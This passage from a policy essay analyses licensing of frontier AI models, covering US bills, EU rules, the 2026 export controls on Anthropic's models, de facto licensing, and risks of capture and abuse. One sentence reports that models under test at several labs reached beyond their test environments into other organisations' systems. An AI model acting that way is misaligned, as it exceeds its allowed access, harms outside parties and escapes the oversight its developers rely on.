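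An older Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, takes a position between the two. According to the text on congress.wiki, it would require anyone deploying an advanced AI system to take part in a federal testing programme first, or be fined at least $1 million a day. Officials would learn what the model could do before its release, but the testing requirement alone would not let them block it, so it is closer to registration than to a licence.

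Amodei's waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days is meant to address a different danger. If a model can do much of the work of building its successor, capabilities could increase faster than people can check them. A licence for public release would not slow that work, because it happens inside the company. Amodei would also let the government block risky training, but he opposes a general pause. His proposal would burden a handful of companies and affect the security researcher only by delaying some later products.

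The EU's rules show how much a government can require without a licence. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the same figure that Sanders and Casar chose for their licence. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the developer doesn't need its approval to begin selling. A developer could therefore publish a model's weights before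 the Commission acted, as it could if a regulator had the power to block releases but used it slowly.

### Whether attackers would go elsewhere

A licence reduces risk only if the people it stops cannot easily find a substitute. In the million-user example, turning away nine of the ten malicious users lowered the chance of disaster from about 9.5% to about 1%, but only if those nine gave up. If each carried on without a model and had a 0.7% chance of success, the chance of disaster would be about 7.1%. If they switched to an open-weight model that gave each a 0.9% chance, it would be about 8.7%. In that case, the authority would have refused some 50,000 harmless people to lower the risk by less than one percentage point.

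Such substitutes already exist. As of late 2026, the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading American ones. An American licence can't stop a foreign company from publishing a model, and a law against downloading it would mainly deter law-abiding people. Sanders and Casar want to address this with international agreements and export controls. Roll Call reports Casar as saying that some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory American pause without such an agreement.

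The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted this problem in their 2023 essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that licensing could not stop capable models from spreading, because training them would keep getting cheaper. They also warned that licensing would concentrate the industry in fewer companies, and recommended strengthening defences against misuse instead.

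Events since then have partly confirmed the argument that capabilities spread. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote in July 2025 that nearly all the other frontier companies, including China's DeepSeek, had already copied the approach behind o1. In 2026 Hugging Face's staff could run a capable Chinese model on their own computers, and a criminal could have done the same. But frontier systems are still expensive to develop. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American firms developing them, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Anthropic has also shown with Claude Mythos Preview that a company can keep a powerful model from the general public for a time. Kapoor and Narayanan were right that a licence cannot keep a capability scarce for ever, but it can plausibly delay its spread.

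Their warning about concentration also deserves more weight than supporters of licensing usually give it. Suppose ten independent suppliers serve ten firms each, and each supplier fails on 1% of days. If a licence drove out all but two suppliers, and each of those served 50 firms, an average of one firm would still be down each day. But if damage grows with the square of the number of firms down at once, the expected damage would be nearly five times as high. A licence meant to prevent misuse could therefore increase systemic harm. The authority could reduce this problem by keeping applications cheap and licensing only the most dangerous capabilities.

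The authority may also approve a model because its tests missed something. Evaluators who give a model a few minutes to solve a problem may not learn what it can do for an attacker who pays for several days. Users may also connect it to tools that the evaluators never tried. If a test detects a dangerous ability 80% of the time and five developers submit equally dangerous models, the chance that it misses at least one is

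1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%,

assuming the errors are independent. This is a reason to test a model more thoroughly if its developer plans to publish the weights, and to start by offering it online, so that some of its unexpected abilities come to light while the developer can still withdraw it.

An imperfect test can still be worth having, since without it developers would release all five models. But an authority that knows its tests are unreliable should not treat a pass as proof of safety. It could approve a model for a few thousand users, examine what they do with it and then decide whether to approve it for everyone else.

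### What a delay is worth

If a licence can only delay the spread of a capability, its value depends on what people do with the extra time. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and the software's maintainers can repair 100 a month. If attackers and defenders get the model on the same day, the flaws stay open to attack for an average of five months each, or 5,000 months in total.

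Now suppose the defenders get the model four months before the attackers. They repair 400 flaws in that time, and the other 600 stay open for an average of three months after the attackers start. The total exposure is 1,800 months, a reduction of 64%. If the delay applied to the defenders too, both sides would start on the same day, and the total would again be 5,000 months.

The speed of repair matters as much as the length of the delay. If maintainers could fix only ten flaws a month, a four-month head start would reduce total exposure by about 8%. VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's ledger suggests that finding flaws is no longer the main obstacle. A government that delays a cyber model should therefore also pay people to repair software. It should include independent researchers in the early group, because their work finding and fixing flaws is part of what makes the delay useful.

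For biological risks, there may be no list of flaws to repair, but a delay could give governments time to build vaccine factories or improve the screening of DNA orders. A delay can also help without any such preparation if the danger is rising. For example, if the yearly chance of an attack doubles every year as models improve, releasing every model six months later would keep the chance at any moment about 29% lower than it would otherwise be. The delay would also postpone medicines the models could help develop, so it is worthwhile only if the danger it avoids is greater than that loss.

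A delay stops protecting people when attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere. If the best open-weight model is six months behind, holding back an American model for nine months gives at most six months of protection. During the other three, the licence mainly restricts people who obey it. Restricting access to a leading model could widen the gap, because other developers can train new models on its outputs. The FRONTIER Act extends emergency orders to later models that rely substantially on a restricted model's outputs, but that extension would be hard to enforce against a foreign company.

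A licensing law could therefore require the authority to review its restrictions whenever a comparable model becomes freely available. If the American model still gave attackers substantially more help than the free one, the authority could keep the restrictions. If it didn't, the researcher should get access, because an attacker could already download a model that helps about as much.

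## Who may issue the licence, and by what procedure

A duty to review old restrictions helps the researcher only if somebody can enforce it. The seventh premise of the licensing argument is that whoever issues the licence has the legal power to do so and follows a fair procedure. The events of 2026 are a good test of this premise, because the American government controlled the release of several frontier models that year although Congress had passed no law to license them.

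### The release controls of 2026

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, whose ability to find and exploit software flaws prompted the White House to prepare an executive order. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in early May to let the Commerce Department evaluate their new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

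President Trump's executive order, signed on 2 June, asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models for 30 days. This period comes before a model's release to selected "trusted partners", which itself precedes public release, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reports that officials would use a classified test of cyber skills to decide which models to cover. The order describes the arrangement as voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) quotes its statement that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

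Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. The company had just released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) analyses the letter that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the company. Anthropic needed a licence before it gave any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not screen out foreigners at short notice, and switched both models off for everybody.

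On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. The same day, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said officials had asked for this, and that it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, after 18 days (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

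The June order called for a framework by 1 August, and the White House finished it by then. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

Over the same summer, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that models under test had reached beyond their test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). Mascellino (2026) describes the accord's four layers in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A developer should monitor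 its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement.

The Accord originally had no dates. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They agreed to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

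### Whether answering a question is an export

Lutnick's letter of 12 June relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

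Both powers are about exports, and it is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as one. A foreigner who uses Fable sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it "a considerable stretch" to call this a release of technology. The department said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release the technology behind it. According to Mayer Brown, three opinions the department issued between 2009 and 2014 treated remote use of software as something other than an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have it.

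The department could answer that selling access to a model gives away part of the technology, because a rival can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories do this. But the risk would justify limits on bulk questioning better than it would justify stopping a Canadian engineer from asking one question. The letter's scope is even harder to defend, because it covered foreigners of every nationality, while the regulation concerns military intelligence in particular countries.

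The Harvard Law Review essay calls the controls' legal backing "novel and uncertain", which seems fair. A court might well have struck the controls down, though they were not plainly unlawful. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers, and the department lifted the controls a week later.

### Is this licensing?

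The June letter created an ordinary legal licence requirement, although officially only for exports. The argument is about everything outside that official scope. Licensing is de facto when firms need official approval in practice, though no law requires it.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case that such a system exists. It concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that the steps together do. When officials asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, the company had just watched its competitor Anthropic lose its two best models. The think tank sees the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, and so considers the government's framework voluntary "in name only".

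A request can work like a legal requirement even if nobody mentions a penalty. Suppose waiting for approval would cost a developer $100 million, and an order to switch off its model would cost $1 billion. If the developer thinks ignoring the request creates more than a 10% chance of such an order, waiting has the lower expected cost.

The administration rejects the label. The June order includes a disclaimer, and Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) describes a new task force that has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities and is also meant to hold back regulation. Companies may also cooperate because they want to. Google,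 Microsoft and xAI agreed to the evaluations in May, before the government had restricted any company's model. However, letting officials examine their models is a smaller concession than waiting for officials' approval.

"De facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened with GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch and called the change "bad news". The company waited 12 days, and a government decision ended the wait. While the framework is secret, outsiders cannot easily tell whether later models have needed the same approval.

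The description does not fit the Accord, under which no official can refuse a release. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, praised its "tremendous self-policing". Amodei, who also signed, called it only "a start". Laws may follow, according to the text, but the Accord itself creates no legal duties. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, release a dangerous model in February and receive the auditor's criticism in June without missing a deadline. Each company also chooses its own auditor, who may hope to be rehired.

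### What a legitimate licensing power needs

A fair licensing system needs at least six things. A legislature should create the power, so that voters can hold somebody responsible for it. The authority should publish its criteria, give reasons when it refuses, and treat similar applicants alike. A refused applicant should be able to challenge the decision in court. Restrictions should end on a set date unless the authority justifies renewing them.

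| Condition | Export controls on Mythos and Fable | GPT-5.6 preview and August framework |
|---|---|---|
| Authority from a legislature | Doubtful, since the 2018 Act may not reach the use of a model | None for mandatory approval |
| Published criteria | Not met | Not met |
| Reasons for refusal | Partly met, since the letter named a risk but gave little detail | Outsiders cannot check |
| Equal treatment | Doubtful, since the letter restricted one company | Outsiders cannot check |
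| Appeal to a court | Partly met, since a customer could sue but export law limits review | Weak, since a request leaves no formal order to challenge |
| End date | The department ended the controls after 18 days, at its own discretion | The preview lasted 12 days; any limit in the framework is secret |

On the first condition, an essay in Just Security argued after the June order that mandatory licensing would need either an existing statute, which the order did not invoke, or a new one. The essay predicted that courts would stop any attempt without plausible statutory backing. The letter of 12 June temporarily avoided that problem by invoking a statute on a different subject.

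The lack of published criteria did the most practical damage. Rozenshtein called the June document "a standardless export letter". It told Anthropic that it needed permission, but the public had no way to know what the company would have to change to get it. The classified thresholds in the executive order may cause similar trouble inside the companies. A critic quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* pointed out that most laboratory staff have no security clearance, so researchers might not know whether the model they were training was covered. A government can publish what a test is for and keep the questions secret, just as learner drivers know which skills they must show but not which route they will drive.

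The government also gave few reasons. It did not publish the letter, which journalists obtained a few days later. The letter cited a risk from foreign military intelligence without explaining which uses of the models were of concern. On 18 June, Rep. Liccardo's office wrote to Lutnick that the decision raised important questions for the wider AI industry (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). That may be legally correct, but a second agency might have noticed that the order would also take the models away from American defenders.

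It is hard to judge whether the government treated Anthropic unfairly. According to Anthropic, the weakness in its safeguards was minor and other companies' models had it too. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found no clear reason why the order singled the company out, and noted speculation that it was targeted because the Department of War had designated it a supply-chain risk in February. But the concern began with findings from Amazon, and two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to hold back, which makes pure retaliation less likely. If the government had published criteria, critics could have compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's models against the same standard.

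Appeals are difficult under either arrangement. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the usual rules for judicial review of agencies, so a challenger has to make a more ambitious argument, such as that the department acted entirely outside its powers. A company that has agreed to a request is worse off, because it would first have to prove that the request was really a threat.

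Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block releases. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company as supporting a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The FRONTIER Act, with its written findings and time limits, would come much closer to such a process than anything the government did in 2026.

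### Speed and secrecy in an emergency

The government acted in June because it feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to Reuters' account of the letter in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). Mayer Brown, which doubts much of the legal reasoning, accepts that the public record gives this worry a factual basis. If a newly released model can write working attacks and somebody has found a way round its safeguards, officials cannot spend six months consulting the public or publish the method while it still works. Smith, writing about licensing in 2024, thought speed might be a regulator's most important quality.

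Suppose a weakness in a model would cause $100 million of damage a day if it were serious, and blocking the model costs its users $20 million a day. Officials think there is a 30% chance that the weakness is serious. Blocking the model then prevents an average of $30 million of damage a day, which is more than it costs, so they should act before they are sure. A week later, engineers conclude that the chance is only 10%. Blocking now prevents an average of $10 million of damage a day and still costs $20 million, so officials should lift the block.

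The example supports giving officials the power to act at once on incomplete evidence. It also shows why orders issued this way should expire quickly, since the officials who issued them may be slow to admit that the evidence has changed. The June controls lasted 18 days, which is short compared with most regulation, but Anthropic's customers could not have known when they would end.

The government also kept more secret than it needed to. Officials had good reason to hide how the safeguards failed, but much less reason to hide that they were imposing a licence, which law they relied on, or what Anthropic had to do to recover its models. Judges already read secret evidence in private, so keeping the details of a software flaw secret need not prevent a hearing.

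An emergency is a poor reason for keeping the August framework secret. The government had two months to write it, and no attack was under way that publication would have helped. The government does have a reason to keep the test itself secret, because a developer who knew the exact threshold might train a model to score just below it. That risk does not justify hiding the rules on who may see a model early, how long a review may take or what happens when the company disagrees.

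The order also suited its stated purpose badly, because nationality is an easy criterion to use in export law but a poor guide to who will misuse a model. If Anthropic had been able to exclude only foreigners, an American criminal could have kept using Fable, while a Canadian who repaired hospital software would have lost access.

### The think tank's fear of abuse

The Center for American Progress accepts that the executive may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it objects to leaving the decision to a president alone. Under the secret framework, it says, an administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic one, giving one party better tools. The administration could approve a model from a company in which the president's family had invested and hold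 back a competitor's. It could also secretly require changes to a model's political output before allowing its release.

These examples are hypothetical, and the think tank opposes the administration on many other subjects. But the system's weakness doesn't depend on who is president. If an official did any of these things, the public would have no published rule to compare the decision with and might never learn about it. The think tank therefore wants Congress to set a clear process, require disclosure and access to the courts, and perhaps give itself the power to override any restriction. Londono and others who favour light regulation would probably dislike some of the AI rules the think tank wants, but a small-government conservative could accept all of these safeguards.

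One critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* goes further, describing the June controls as the worst version of a licensing regime, "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". The critic suspected that the administration was not very frightened by the model and mainly wanted to hurt Anthropic, with which it had quarrelled about military uses. The quarrel is real and gives officials a motive, but it does not show that the motive was decisive, especially since the government lifted the controls while the quarrel continued.

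### How established companies gain

Better procedure would not satisfy people who object to licensing itself. One of their objections is regulatory capture, in which regulated companies come to steer their regulator for their own benefit. Axios reported that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, made this charge in late 2026 against the legislation Amodei had outlined in November.

Licensing can favour large companies over start-ups. If a licence costs $5 million, a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue gives up 0.01% of it, while a start-up with $20 million in the bank gives up a quarter of its money and has to pay its staff while it waits. If the licence keeps out one competitor that would have taken $1 billion a year from the large company, the company gains 200 times what it paid. It can therefore sincerely support licensing and also profit from it, and outsiders will find it hard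 to tell which motive is stronger.

Each part of a proposal should be judged separately, because a rule can be good even if the motive behind it is suspicious. Amodei's proposed waiting period would mostly slow whichever company is ahead, which could let a competitor catch up. Sacks's charge is therefore weak against that part, but it is stronger against compulsory risk assessments and outside tests, which cost a smaller company nearly as much as a larger one.

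Companies can also capture a government by keeping its rules weak. Trump was due to sign a broader version of the executive order on 21 May. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he postponed the signing after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. The calls may have improved the order, but they also show that well-connected people can influence policy even when there is no licensing agency to capture.

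The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues for lighter rules. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, observes that many members of the incoming Congress want heavy regulation, but that any law must survive the veto of a president who does not. He sees this as a chance to pass light legislation that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Light rules keep entry costs down, but having no licensing law does not guarantee light regulation. In June, Anthropic's customers lost two models overnight under a statute that Congress had passed for other purposes.

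### How officials gain

The other objection is that officials could abuse the power to license. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that if the White House vets models before release, it becomes the only obstacle between a developer and its revenue, and can demand concessions in return for approval. The first concessions might serve the public, but later ones could restrict what models say. The institute cites China, where the government decides which AI products people may use and what those products may tell them.

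An official can use this power just by delaying approval. If a model would earn $30 million a day, a month's delay would cost the developer $900 million. To avoid that, the developer might willingly change how its model describes the president's record, and it would have good reason to keep the bargain quiet. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, that officials may not coerce companies into punishing or suppressing views they dislike, but that rule helps only if somebody complains and can prove the threat.

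A corrupt official who licenses lorry drivers can take bribes, but one who licenses AI could also influence what the public reads, a danger that most licences lack. Because millions of people get information from a few models, a concession from one developer could affect more readers than pressure on a newspaper would.

Secrecy makes the danger worse, because people can hardly give or refuse collective consent to a restriction they are not allowed to read. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that treating frontier AI as a security matter quietly moves the question of who may use it out of open politics.

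### What the usual replies leave unanswered

One reply is to give the power to an independent agency. Smith considers giving licensing to the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new commission, and sees drawbacks in each. Commissioners with fixed terms would have less reason to please a president, but only if the president could not dismiss them at will. Independence from politicians also does little to prevent capture by companies. As Smith notes, most people who understand these models work in industry or universities, so a commission would have to recruit from the companies it regulates and would later lose staff to them. It could pay more and bar staff from joining a licensed company for a year or two after they leave, but that restriction would deter some good candidates.

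Exempting small developers removes most of the entry costs. A start-up could grow without applying for anything until it trained a model near the frontier. But a company just below the limit might stop growing or sell itself to a large company that already has a licence. An exemption based only on size would also miss dangerous models from small laboratories.

Open records would let outsiders look for favouritism, but with only a handful of frontier developers, there may never be enough applications to prove bias from approval rates. Suppose the authority approves nine of ten applications from companies that support the government and six of ten from other companies. If it had picked its 15 approvals at random from the 20 applications, it would have favoured the government's supporters at least this much about 15% of the time. Written reasons would help more, since a reader could see whether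 the authority had approved one model despite a weakness it cited when rejecting another. Even then, the most sensitive passages would be secret, and a dishonest official would hide a bad reason there.

Deadlines also offer protection, because officials would gain nothing by waiting if a licence were granted automatically unless the authority objected within 60 days. But an authority with too few staff would then let dangerous models through. For published weights, the law would therefore have to forbid release until the authority decides, and allow a quick appeal to a judge if it takes too long.

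These replies reduce the danger of abuse by different amounts, but none removes it, and all of them work better when the licence is narrow. An authority that reviews only models with a measured ability to help design pathogens has few decisions to make and would struggle to justify asking about politics, whereas one that reviews every frontier model can always find a pretext for such questions. People who distrust officials therefore have a good reason to prefer a narrow licence.

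### Whether a good reason can replace legal authority

Suppose the other six premises hold for some model, so that it creates a grave risk that nobody has accepted, and only requiring permission in advance would prevent it. If Congress has passed no law requiring a licence, may a president or minister require one anyway?

The six premises show that the state may restrict people, but not that any particular official may do it. A police officer who is right that a house contains a bomb factory still usually needs a warrant, because the rule also has to protect people from officers who are wrong or malicious but just as sure of themselves. American courts have applied similar reasoning to presidents. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that he thought would endanger the troops. The Supreme Court did not need to decide whether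 he was right about the danger, and ruled against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power to do so.

An unlawful licence may also fail to protect anyone. A court can strike it down when it is most needed, and companies that doubt its legality may look for ways around it. RANE warned that the June restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese competitors sell their own models. Foreign customers who lose a service overnight, without a reason or a date for its return, will want a supplier whose service cannot be cut off this way.

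Officials may arguably act without clear legal power when waiting would be disastrous. A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into an empty cabin to survive, although she owes the owner for the door. If a developer were about to publish the weights of a model that could help thousands of people make a pandemic pathogen, and Congress could not meet for three days, an official who stopped the release without that power would probably have done the right thing. In 1861, when the Civil War was beginning and Congress was away, President Lincoln took several steps that he admitted might exceed his powers. He called Congress into session and asked it to approve them.

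The exception covers only the time that the legislature needs to act. It is strongest where the harm would be irreversible, and it doesn't cover an official who could have asked for authority but chose not to. The action of 12 June might have qualified for a few days if officials honestly believed that foreign intelligence services were about to exploit Fable, although victims could have repaired most of the likely damage. The exception doesn't cover the unpublished framework, because Congress has had time to debate it since August, although its members would first need permission to read it.
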